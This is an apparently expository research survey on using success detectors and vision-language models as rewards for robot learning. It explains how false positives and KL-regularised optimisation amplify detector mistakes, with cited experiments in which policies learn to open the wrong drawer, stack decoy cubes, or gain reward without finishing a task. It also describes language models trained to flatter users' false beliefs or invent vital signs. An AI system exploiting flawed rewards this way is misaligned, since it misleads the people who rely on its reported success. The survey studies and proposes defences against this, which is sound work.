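Many training systems check for success at every time step and end the episode at the first positive report. Suppose each check of an unfinished task has a 1% chance of a false positive, independent of the other checks. The chance of at least one false positive in T checks is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^T

With 200 checks, about 87% of failing episodes are wrongly labelled as successes. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) uses the same formula for false alarms by a supervisor who can stop a robot in an emergency.

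Repeated checks have the opposite effect on false negatives. If the block stays in the drawer and the detector has an independent 30% chance of missing the completion at each check, it misses the completion five times in a row only 0.2% of the time. By contrast, a 1% false positive rate per check gives an 87% chance of at least one false positive over the whole episode.

False positives also reduce the incentive to finish the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at the first positive report, and a perfect detector, a robot that completes the task at step 100 earns 0.37 and an idle robot earns 0. With a 1% false positive rate per check, the idle robot earns 0.49 on average and the one that would finish at step 100 earns 0.56. The advantage of finishing therefore shrinks from 0.37 to 0.08.

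The robot loses experience as well as incentive. An episode that would succeed at step 100 has a 63% chance of ending before then, so the robot gets less practice at the last part of the task. Pronovost and colleagues measured a similar loss in a simulated control task. When 99% of episodes would contain a false alarm, their method's success rate fell from 99% to 61%. When the supervisor instead missed 99% of the moments that called for a stop, the success rate fell only to 95%. This is only an analogy because their stops carry a penalty instead of a reward, but in both settings a false positive prevents the learner from experiencing the rest of the episode.

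A common remedy is to require several positive reports in a row. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 1%, requiring three in a row reduces the share of failing episodes accepted within 200 checks from 87% to about 0.02%.

Errors in neighbouring images are rarely independent, however. Suppose the overall rate is still 1%, but each false positive has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The errors now come in runs, so only 19% of failing episodes contain any. Requiring three positives in a row lowers this only to about 16%, because most runs are at least that long. *Robometer* reports that in cluttered scenes, the RoboReward model frequently gave its top score, which counted as success and ended the episode, while the robot was handling the wrong object. Such errors probably persist across frames, because the robot is still handling the wrong object in the next one.

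### Corrupting a correct reward

Lin and colleagues tested the two errors by deliberately corrupting a correct reward. A simulated robot arm had to move its gripper to a target position. In some runs they created false positives by changing a share of the negative rewards to positive, and in others they created false negatives by doing the reverse. The arm still learned when a very large share of its positive rewards had been removed, but its performance fell sharply as the share of false positives rose.

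Two features of the experiment favoured this result. First, the arm spends most of its time away from the target, so false positives outnumber false negatives when the two error rates are equal. If 50 of 1,000 rewards should be positive, a 10% false negative rate corrupts 5 of them, while a 10% false positive rate corrupts 95 of the other 950. This imbalance is realistic for a robot that usually fails. The second feature, which is less typical, is that the training algorithm used goal relabelling, which replaces the target of a recorded attempt with a position the arm reached. This turns failed attempts into examples of success at a different goal, so the arm keeps receiving positive rewards even when the detector misses many successes.

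Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, ran a similar comparison in video games and grid worlds where an agent follows a list of written instructions. They simulated two flawed versions of a reward model that could identify every completed instruction. One version left out the reward for x% of the states that should have earned it. The other rewarded every completed instruction but also gave a one-time bonus of 0.1 at each of the wrong locations in a set covering x% of the map. The false bonuses lowered the final score more than the missing rewards did. Here too the errors were unequal in number, because a map has far more locations than instructions, but each false bonus was only a tenth the size of a proper reward.

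Huang and colleagues also found that agents trained with real vision-language reward models often did worse than agents trained without them. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, a standard algorithm scored 16.8 without the extra rewards and 9.4 or 10.8 with them, depending on the model. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, one agent received rewards for falling off cliffs. Their theoretical explanation is that a false positive overstates a state's value, because the agent still has to go back and complete the instruction. A missed reward understates the value, which in their analysis does not raise the upper limit on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one.

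### When a detection advances the step index

In a task with several steps, a false positive can change what the robot tries to do next. If the detector wrongly reports that the gripper holds the block, the robot earns the grasping bonus and moves on to the drawer with an empty gripper. After a false negative, the robot stays on the grasping step and the detector can check again.

Zhang and colleagues, whose RoboStep system uses a vision-language model to confirm each step, compared the two kinds of error on three simulated tasks: pulling a handle, pulling a lever and sweeping an object into a target area. They replaced the model with an artificial detector that had access to the true state and made random errors at chosen rates. They trained three policies per task for each of 28 combinations of error rates, 252 policies in total, and evaluated each on 50 new episodes. Average success was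 94.0% without errors, 66.0% with a 30% false negative rate alone, and 21.8% with a 30% false positive rate alone.

Both settings have J = 0.7, so by the formula for a single verdict, they should reduce the learning signal equally. The errors were random, so the policy could not learn to trigger them. Most of the difference must therefore come from what happens after the detector's report. False negatives still caused a loss of 28 percentage points. The artificial detector ran when simulator conditions suggested a step might be complete and otherwise once every 64 time steps, so the robot could wait for some time after a rejected completion.

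The error rates in this experiment apply to each query, so frequent queries create more chances for a false positive. If a step remains unfinished for 128 time steps and the false positive rate is 30%, querying once in that time advances the index too early 30% of the time, and querying eight times does so 94% of the time. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues put the vision-language model back and queried it at fixed intervals. The table shows the average success over three training runs.

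| Benchmark | Short interval | Middle interval | Long interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 12.7% (every 16 steps) | 23.6% (every 64) | 31.4% (every 128) |
| ManiSkill | 31.3% (every 8 steps) | 43.7% (every 16) | 38.3% (every 32) |
| SoftGym | 28.6% (every 8 steps) | 27.1% (every 16) | 28.2% (every 32) |

Less frequent queries were clearly better on Meta-World. The middle interval worked best on ManiSkill, perhaps because longer waits delayed correct advances. The interval made almost no difference on SoftGym. Zhang and colleagues think premature advances explain the poor results with frequent queries, but they did not label individual errors to check this.

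Results with five real vision-language models were less clear-cut. Zhang and colleagues measured each model's errors on 200 finished and 200 unfinished examples per task, then trained a policy with it. On the sweeping task, the most successful policy (58%) came from the model with the highest false positive rate, 89.5%. That model also missed 24.5% of completions, so its J was below zero. On the lever task, the model with the lowest false positive rate, 38.5%, produced a policy that never succeeded. These policy results come from one training run each. The policies also learned from dense rewards computed from simulator data, although the model's answers determined which step's reward applied. Even so, the results show that error rates on a fixed set of examples can be a poor guide to how well a detector trains a policy.

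The same asymmetry appears when a detector only directs a policy that has already been trained. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, tested a system in which a vision-language model gives a two-armed robot one short command at a time, and a success detector decides when the robot has finished each command. In simulation, adding 10% random errors of either kind did no harm. At 30% and 50%, false positives reduced success sharply, while false negatives reduced it moderately. False positives probably did more damage because they made the planner move on from commands that the robot hadn't finished.

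Hu and colleagues warn that their test probably understates the harm of false negatives. In the test, each check could correct the last one, but a real detector that misses a completion may keep missing it while the scene stays the same. The robot could then spend the rest of its time on a command it has already carried out.

### When false negatives starve learning

False negatives are most harmful when successes are rare. Suppose an untrained robot succeeds in 1% of its episodes. With a perfect detector, it has a 63% chance of receiving at least one reward in its first 100 episodes. If the detector misses 80% of completions, the chance drops to 18%. With a sparse reward, the policy learns nothing from the successes that the detector misses. A robot that starts from good demonstrations succeeds more often, so it can still learn when the detector misses more of its successes.

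Systematic false negatives can prevent learning altogether. For example, if all the detector's training images show the block on the left side of the drawer and the robot's first successes all put it on the right, the detector may reject every one. The robot then gets no reward for putting the block anywhere, so it can't learn to put it on the left instead. Gupta and Joshi report the same problem in language models, where progress stalls if a grader rejects correct answers across a whole subject area.

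Lin and colleagues took the preference for false negatives to its limit by giving a reward only when the robot's observation exactly matched a target image. This reward has no false positives, but two camera images are never identical, so the robot would never receive it without goal relabelling. In 45% of training samples, they replaced the target with the next observation, which guarantees a positive reward. In another 45%, they replaced it with an observation from later in the same episode, and in 10% they left it unchanged. They also discarded samples with no reward if the policy's own estimates suggested that the robot had reached its target.

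With these additions, the robot learned tasks such as pushing a rope into the shape shown in an image, about as well as it did with a reward based on the true state. But relabelling needs a policy that can pursue many different goals. An attempt that leaves a block on the floor can be relabelled as a success at putting it there, but it doesn't provide an example of a block in a drawer.

Huang and colleagues' remedy for false positives had the same limit. They gave a reward of 1 only when the match between the agent's behaviour and the instruction exceeded a high threshold, and gave it only once. For one reward model, this raised the score in a grid-world task from 12.4 to 31.2. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are extremely rare, the score barely changed, from 0.142 to 0.137. It reached 0.267 only when they also reduced rewards that came too often and added a bonus for exploring new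 situations. The original reward model with just the exploration bonus scored 0.176. Removing false positives therefore helped most once the agent had another reason to keep exploring.

### Choosing a threshold

Raising the threshold on a detector's score usually reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show this in *VLAW* with a vision-language model that they fine-tuned to judge videos of robot attempts. When asked for a yes or no, the model accepted too many failures, so they counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. The table compares both rules on 40 hand-labelled attempts.

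| | Direct yes or no | Threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Failures accepted | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Precision | 65% | 83% |
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 65% |
| J | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Accuracy hardly changes, because the threshold removes six false positives but adds five false negatives. Whether the threshold helps depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Guo and colleagues used the model to select training examples from attempts in a learned video simulator, which generated 500 per task in each round. Rejecting a success does little harm when the simulator can easily generate more, but an accepted failure becomes an example for the policy to imitate. On a physical robot, each rejected success wastes time on the hardware.

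The choice of threshold depends as much on the policy's success rate as on the harm each kind of error does. Suppose the same two rules judge 1,000 attempts by a policy that succeeds only 5% of the time. The direct answer accepts 34 of the 50 successes and 422 of the 950 failures. The threshold of 0.8 accepts 23 successes and 106 failures. It removes 316 false positives and loses 11 successes, but its precision is still only 18%. A threshold that looks strict on an even mix of successes and failures can therefore be far too lenient at the start of training, when losing a success also does the most harm.

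The sample contains only 18 failures, so accepting 2 of them is compatible with a true false positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 35%. Guo and colleagues also did not train policies with both rules, so the table shows that the threshold selects cleaner data, but not how much the policy gains from it.

No single threshold suits every detector. *PAKT* uses 0.85 and Robometer uses 0.6, but a score of 0.85 from one network doesn't mean the same as 0.85 from another. Raising the threshold also helps only if failures tend to score lower than successes. On the *CriticHack* drawer task, where attempts on the wrong drawer passed more often than successes, a higher threshold could well remove more successes than failures.

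### Failures that the sensors don't reveal

A threshold can't separate a success from a failure if both produce the same sensor readings. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, studied how much two kinds of sensor reveal about false successes, which are failed episodes that the robot recorded as successful. A simulated two-armed robot either passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. Bedi varied the friction and starting positions so that some attempts failed naturally, then kept 500 attempts per task that looked successful to a simple check based on joint data. Of these, 48% of the cube transfers and 32% of the insertions had failed.

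Bedi then trained one detector on the arms' joint velocities and another on the object's position and visible size in the final camera image. The table shows the share of false successes each detector caught and the share of real successes it kept, on 150 test episodes per task.

| Task | Sensor | False successes caught | Real successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joints | 97% | 98% |
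| Cube transfer | Camera | 99% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | Joints | 65% | 81% |
| Peg insertion | Camera | 94% | 99% |

For the cube, the joint data were almost as informative as the camera, because a failed transfer changes the weight an arm carries, which affects its movement. A peg that stops just outside its socket affects the joint data much less. The joint detector missed about a third of these failures and rejected almost a fifth of the real insertions.

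Bedi considers even the joint results too optimistic. Some differences in joint velocity were as small as one part in a thousand. A noiseless simulator records these perfectly, but sensor noise on a real robot would hide them. The arms' controller also had access to the peg's exact position and adjusted the movement to it, so the joint data contained clues about the peg that another controller might not provide. The camera had favourable conditions too, because the software could pick out the object by its colour in a clean, simulated image.

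## How policy training amplifies a detector's mistakes

Suppose a robot learning to put a block in a drawer instead closes the empty drawer in one of every hundred attempts. The detector scores these attempts slightly above real successes, perhaps because the gripper never blocks the camera. This error hardly matters in a collection of recordings because it is so rare, but training can make it common if the detector supplies the reward.

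Training can amplify the detector's mistakes just by making the robot repeat some of its existing behaviours more often than others, even if the robot learns no new behaviour.

### How training reweights behaviour

Many training methods penalise the policy for departing from its starting point. The usual choice is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces episode τ, and π(τ) the probability that the new policy does. The divergence is

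KL = Σ π(τ)·log(π(τ)/π₀(τ))

where the sum runs over all possible episodes. It is 0 if the two policies behave identically. If success and failure were the only possible episodes, a policy that improved from 50% to 90% success would have a KL of 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.37. Training then maximises

average reward − β·KL

where β sets the cost of departing from the starting policy. The best policy under this objective is

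π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β)

The new probability of an episode is its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one episode to another can't improve the objective, so r(τ) − β·log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) must be the same for every episode. Solving for π(τ) gives the formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

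The table applies the formula to the invented drawer robot. At the start, 20% of its attempts succeed and score 0.9, 79% fail in ordinary ways and score 0.1, and 1% end with the drawer closed but empty and score 0.95. The quantity 1/β measures the strength of optimisation, though some papers call this quantity β.

| 1/β | Success | Ordinary failure | Empty drawer closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 20% | 79% | 1% |
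| 1 | 35% | 63% | 2% |
| 10 | 92% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 100 | 12% | 0% | 88% |

At 1/β = 10, training appears very successful, although the robot closes the empty drawer almost eight times as often as before. At 1/β = 100, the empty drawer's 0.05 advantage in reward multiplies the odds of closing it rather than succeeding by exp(5), or about 148, and the success rate falls below its initial level.

A failure can become more common without scoring higher than success. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies why language models learn to agree with users' false beliefs, and derives the exact condition for a behaviour to become more common. Under weak optimisation, this happens if the behaviour's average reward exceeds the average reward of everything else the starting policy does. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter most, so a few extremely high-scoring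 examples can make a behaviour more common even if its average reward is low.

If the detector outputs only yes or no, successes and false positives receive the same reward, so the formula preserves their ratio. The drawer robot would start with 20 successes for every empty drawer it closed and end with the same ratio, or about 95% success. This is an advantage of a threshold over a raw score, but discounting can remove it, because closing an empty drawer is quicker and so earns more reward.

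Actual training can also change the share of accepted answers that are wrong, even when the formula predicts that it will stay the same. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a small language model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. At the start, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. This share fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared the same one, the share averaged 16.0%, with a wide spread between runs, and at a higher learning rate it rose by about 60 percentage points.

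This happened because one network answered all the problems. Rewarding a wrong answer to one problem made the network more likely to give that answer to the others, and each time the checker rejected the answer, the network became less likely to give it. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the effect disappeared. If robot policies behave similarly, a detector that accepts an empty closed drawer in every kitchen is more dangerous than one that makes the same number of unrelated mistakes.

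### Low average error and high regret

A detector's test error is an average over a fixed set of data. The measure that matters is regret, which is how much worse the trained policy scores on the true reward than a policy trained on that reward would. According to Luo and colleagues in *CriticHack*, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learned reward can predict well and still lead to high regret after optimisation.

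In the invented robot example, the detector gives a score of 0.95 for closing an empty drawer, when the correct score is 0. Only 1% of the starting policy's attempts end this way, so the mistake adds less than 0.01 to the detector's average error. At 1/β = 100, 88% of attempts end this way and the mistake adds 0.84, even though the detector has not changed.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, turned this intuition into a bound. In the notation used here:

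regret ≤ (1/2β) × coverage factor × variance of the reward error

The variance measures how much the error differs between outcomes in the labelled data. An error that is the same for every outcome does no harm, because it doesn't change which outcome scores higher. The coverage factor is based on the ratio between how often an optimised policy produces an outcome and how often that outcome appears in the labelled data. It is the largest such ratio for any outcome and any policy optimised for the learned reward, the true reward or a blend of the two. If the labelled data come from the starting policy, the empty drawer alone makes the coverage factor at least 88. With 1/β = 100 and an error variance of 0.014, the bound is over 60, which is useless for a success rate that can't exceed 1.

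Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested how the choice of labelled data affects the outcome. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and a flawed judge rewarded it for agreeing. The model initially gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising for the judge's score raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers still left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were right and so didn't reveal the problem. With 256 labels on answers chosen to cover what optimisation might make common, the error rate fell to 2.1%. The researchers calculated these results from the reweighting formula, but they found the same pattern when they trained a model to write medical notes. Even after they corrected that judge using ordinary notes, training raised the share of notes with at least three invented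 vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%.

Until recently, researchers had little direct evidence of how policy training amplifies a detector's mistakes in robots. *No Free Checker*, a survey of methods for verifying robot behaviour, noted in September 2026 that nobody had yet measured how far a robot verifier's agreement with people diverges from the quality of the policy it trains. It argues that average accuracy is enough for sorting recordings, but that a training reward must have no region that the policy can exploit.

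### When success and failure rise together

*CriticHack* supplied much of the missing evidence in October 2026. Luo and colleagues (a different team from the one behind HIL-SERL) trained robot policies on learned rewards. They used simulator data that the reward models could not access to record what the robots actually did.

In the main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. If the arm fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. The starting policy was a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations, a network that turns random noise into short sequences of movements.

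Each training run consisted of 40 rounds of 126 episodes. At the end of each episode, the policy received a single reward, the success probability from *Robometer*, which was trained on over a million robot and human videos. Control runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of episodes, but their reward was how far the middle drawer was actually open, divided by 54 mm. The table shows the changes in percentage points over 512 test episodes per policy. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of its test episodes and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%.

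| Reward | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

After training on Robometer's score, the robot succeeded in about 27% of its attempts and opened the wrong drawer in about 25%. Its success rate had risen by more than half, so an engineer who tracked only that rate would have concluded that the reward was working.

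Comparison with the control runs shows that the reward caused the problem. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs, but by at most 4.1 points in the five control runs. The average difference was 9.2 points, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 13.0. Adding three more runs with each reward lowered the estimate to 8.3 points. The Robometer and control policies had moved about equally far from the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence.

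These figures leave out attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, because those count as successes. Across all attempts, the share in which the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out rose by 15.7 percentage points under Robometer and by 5.0 under true completion.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second starting policy that had already been trained with learned rewards. The success rate rose by 8.4 points and the wrong-object failure rate by 3.8. When they compared the same test episodes before and after training, across five runs, 302 ordinary failures had become successes and 189 had become wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes had become wrong-object failures. Training mostly taught the policy to go for a drawer where it had previously acted without a clear target, but it sometimes chose the wrong drawer.

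The reweighting formula explains this result. For the first starting policy, Robometer's mean score was .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-object failures and .32 over all attempts, which implies a mean of about .18 for the other failures. The table uses each class's mean score for every attempt in that class and sets 1/β = 1.

| Outcome | Starting share | Mean score | Share × exp(score) | New share |
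|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 0.33 | 23% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | .61 | 0.26 | 18% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | .18 | 0.82 | 58% |

Robometer scores both successes and wrong-object failures far above the mean of .32, so training makes both more common and the other failures less common. Successes score .03 higher than wrong-object failures, but this gap does almost nothing to slow the growth of wrong-object failures.

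Luo and colleagues did the calculation more precisely by reweighting each of the 512 starting attempts by its own score. They chose β so that the average score rose as much as it had in training, so the formula only had to predict how the outcomes would shift. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Across all eight Robometer runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula may have underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures because it can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, while training also creates new ones.

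The learned behaviour also carried over to a real arm. The researchers built a physical copy of the simulated cabinet and ran the trained policies on it without further training. Three policies per reward made 40 attempts each, and the starting policy made 120. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of attempts with the starting policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on true completion. The difference between the two rewards was 14.2 points, with a wide 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Success rose from 10.8% with the starting policy to 17.5% after Robometer training and 20.0% after training on true completion. The experiment didn't measure how much of the behaviour a robot would pick up if all its training took place on hardware.

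### How a good AUROC hid the problem

Robometer would have passed an ordinary accuracy test on this task. Its AUROC for telling successes from failures was .850 on the starting policy's attempts. For telling successes from wrong-object failures alone, it was .539, hardly better than guessing.

The two numbers are compatible because AUROC averages over pairs of one success and one failure, and most failures were easy to recognise. Of the starting policy's 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, such as barely moving any drawer. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was .914. The overall figure is the weighted average:

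(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been .76. Researchers use the term hidden stratification for this problem, in which a good overall result conceals poor performance on a subgroup. Here, training also made the wrong-object failures more common. For the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, the overall AUROC was .813 but the AUROC against wrong-object failures was .372, so Robometer usually scored attempts on the wrong drawer higher than successes. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 were wrong-object failures.

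The researchers then changed the instruction and scored the same videos again. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, Robometer's scores for drawer opening dropped to almost zero, so the text clearly affected its scores. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer scored higher on average (.75) than those that opened the top one (.60). Robometer distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but didn't reliably match the instruction to the right drawer.

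This also ruled out a simple repair, which is to score each video under the correct instruction, subtract its score under an instruction to open the wrong drawer, and use the difference as the reward. That difference ranked successes below wrong-object failures in about 81% of pairs.

### The two patterns of exploitation

The classic sign of exploitation is that the detector's score keeps rising while true success falls. For the invented drawer robot, this starts at about 1/β = 8, when training has almost eliminated the ordinary failures. After that, the higher-scoring failure becomes more common almost entirely by replacing successes. An engineer can catch this by measuring true success at intervals, and can stop training when it starts to fall.

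In the main *CriticHack* experiments, true success rose together with the failures, so that safeguard would never have triggered. Both rise while ordinary failures are still common and score well below successes and the exploiting behaviour. Stopping training earlier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40.

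In a separate experiment with the same task and reward model, Luo and colleagues also produced the classic pattern. They froze the second starting policy's network and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise sequences to feed into it. Wrong-object failures from this policy already scored higher on average than successes. In two runs with one of the training algorithms, the policy settled on the highest-scoring sequences. Successes fell from 22 to 8 out of 128 test episodes, while wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107. Training on the true outcome instead led to 112 successes, so the task was learnable under the same restriction.

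Not every learned reward caused this. The restricted experiment used Robometer and an older image-and-text model as rewards on the drawer task and a stacking task, and wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of its 20 runs. With the older model, they clearly increased on stacking but not on the drawer task. Across 26 combinations of run and task version, the reweighting formula's predictions correlated strongly with the measured changes (rank correlation of .89 for wrong-object failures and .79 for success).

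In some cases, true success never rises. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* describes a simulated nut-assembly task in which a vision-language model often labeled the task complete before the arm had finished it. In five training runs, the arm collected more and more reward but never completed the task. This failure is easier to notice than the *CriticHack* result, because anyone who watches a few episodes will see that the robot has learned nothing useful.

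### Checking the starting policy's failures

Since the reweighting formula depends only on what the starting policy does and how the detector scores it, engineers can look for trouble before training. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the starting policy on a set of test episodes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
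4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

The last step requires judging which attempts could replace one another. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so the overall mean was the right comparison. The researchers' second task shows why the overall mean isn't always the right comparison.

In that task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube, either blue or a similar red, lay nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so it tended to pick up the other cube if the two were swapped. The choice was therefore between stacking the decoy and stacking the target, and ordinary failures had little bearing on it. Robometer gave higher scores when the cube came from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was.

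The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks only if the decoy was in the second position. They predicted no increase for the version with both decoy colours, because the policy chose one position for both colours and the average score favoured the target's position. They fixed these predictions before training three policies for each version.

| Target's position | Decoy | Predicted increase | Wrong-object stacks before | After Robometer training |
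|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Similar red | Yes | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Similar red | No | 18% | 0% |
| First | Similar red or blue | No | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first version, training on the true outcome eliminated wrong-object stacks, so Robometer's reward was again responsible for the increase. In the other two versions, training on Robometer's reward raised true success to 88% and 84%. Whether the same detector helped or harmed training on this task depended on where the cubes lay.

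The check was right in all nine studies, five with drawers and four with stacking, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. It needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, people would have to label the attempts, which is feasible for a few hundred videos. When the researchers scored their hardware videos, the starting policy's wrong-object failures averaged .59, compared with an overall mean of .10, so the check would have given a warning there too.

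Nine out of nine is encouraging, but these studies cover only two tasks, and several share a starting policy. The result also depends on choosing the right comparison. With the target in the second position, wrong-object stacks averaged a score of .52, while all attempts averaged .34. An engineer who used the overall mean would have rejected a reward that worked. Avoiding this mistake requires understanding how the policy chooses between objects, which may be difficult in a cluttered kitchen.

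Rare failures are a bigger problem. If the robot closes an empty drawer in 1% of its attempts, there is a 30% chance that 120 attempts will include no example of it. Dandapanthula and colleagues found the same weakness in labels drawn from a model's ordinary output. The check also requires someone to name the failure class in advance, and it can't score behaviour that first appears during training. It works best for a failure that is already fairly common, such as the wrong-drawer failure, at 14%.

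### Removing the reward for the wrong object

If the check shows a problem, the reward has to change, since gentler training only slows the increase. Luo and colleagues fixed theirs by editing the images that Robometer scored. After each simulated episode, their software returned to the moment of each of the eight frames, moved every object the instruction didn't mention back to its initial position, and rendered the frame again. The robot and the requested object stayed where they were. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, Robometer now received images of an arm moving beside a closed drawer.

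On the starting policy's attempts, this re-rendered reward lowered the mean score for wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, below the new overall mean of .27. The mean for successes fell only from .64 to .61. The check therefore predicted no increase in wrong-object failures, and training confirmed this. Over three runs on the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the true reward. In the version of the stacking task where Robometer had failed, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the three drawer policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on the original score. The two groups had about the same success rate.

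Two further tests support the explanation. In the first, the software re-rendered the final scene without moving any objects back, and wrong-object failures increased as before, so re-rendering alone didn't cause the improvement. In the second, the researchers cancelled the reward whenever an unmentioned object moved by more than 1 mm. Training on this rule reduced successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer.

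Re-rendering needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore each moment of the episode and software that can identify which objects the instruction mentions. A camera on a real robot can't photograph the same scene with one drawer put back. A policy can train in simulation and then move to hardware, as these did, but only if the task can be simulated well.

A success detector trained for the specific task can solve the same problem if its negative examples include the relevant failures. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 labelled drawer attempts, many of them by policies already trained to maximise a learned reward. It gave the second starting policy's wrong-object failures a mean score of .05, below its overall mean of .12. Over six training runs with this classifier as the only reward, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures fell by 1.2 points,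 which is indistinguishable from zero. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's gave no measurable improvement. On this task, a few hundred labels that covered the relevant mistake were more useful than a general model trained on a million videos.

The re-rendered reward also can't correct a detector that misjudges the right object. It only removes credit for moving the wrong one. If the instruction is to put the block in the drawer and close it, the software leaves both the block and the drawer where they are, because both are part of the instruction. A robot that closes the drawer with the block still on the table would get the same score as it would without re-rendering.

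## Pretrained vision-language models as success detectors

The small classifier that learned to tell a cabinet's middle drawer from its upper one needed 384 labelled attempts, and it can't judge whether a robot has stacked two cubes. A robot with fifty tasks might need fifty such classifiers. A single pretrained vision-language model could replace them all. It has already learned what drawers, blocks and lids look like from large collections of images and text, so engineers can switch tasks by changing the written instruction. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether its judgments are reliable enough to train a policy on.

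### From frames and an instruction to a reward

The vision-language model receives some frames from the episode and an instruction such as "put the block in the drawer and close it". Engineers can turn its output into a reward in several ways.

| Output | Use as a reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 for yes, 0 for no | The basic detector in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* |
| Probability of the word "true" | Its logarithm, as a graded score | TOPReward |
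| Score from 1 to 5 | The score itself, or only a 5 counts as success | *RoboReward* |
| Probability from an added output layer | Success if it exceeds a threshold | *Robometer* |

The second method works because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it produces one. For example, the model might give "true" a probability of 0.55 when a block is held above the drawer and 0.95 when the block is inside it. It would answer "true" in both cases, but the probabilities would still distinguish the two scenes.

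Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, treated success detection as answering a question about a video. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a DeepMind vision-language model, on eight-frame clips covering about seven seconds each. People had marked whether and when each recorded attempt succeeded. They applied the same method to a simulated playroom, a real robot and videos of people doing everyday activities. Most experiments measured accuracy on stored recordings, and one used the detector to select episodes for a policy to imitate. None tested what happens when a policy trains to raise the detector's score.

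Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, did run that test, and without any fine-tuning. They used CLIP models, which convert images and sentences into vectors and give matching pairs similar ones. Let c(l) be the similarity between the current image and a description l. The detector's probability that the agent has achieved goal l is

p = exp(c(l)/τ) / Σ exp(c(l′)/τ)

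where the sum runs over a fixed list of goals that includes l, and τ controls how strongly p favours the best match. The agent gets a reward of 1 and the episode ends if p exceeds a threshold.

This probability depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the list contains "block in the drawer", "block on the table" and "block on the floor", with similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. With τ = 0.05, the first goal gets a probability of 0.67. Now suppose the image shows a closed, empty drawer and no block, and all three similarities drop by 0.10. The probability is still 0.67, because it depends only on the differences between the similarities. Adding "empty drawer" to the list might fix this case, but only if someone anticipates it.

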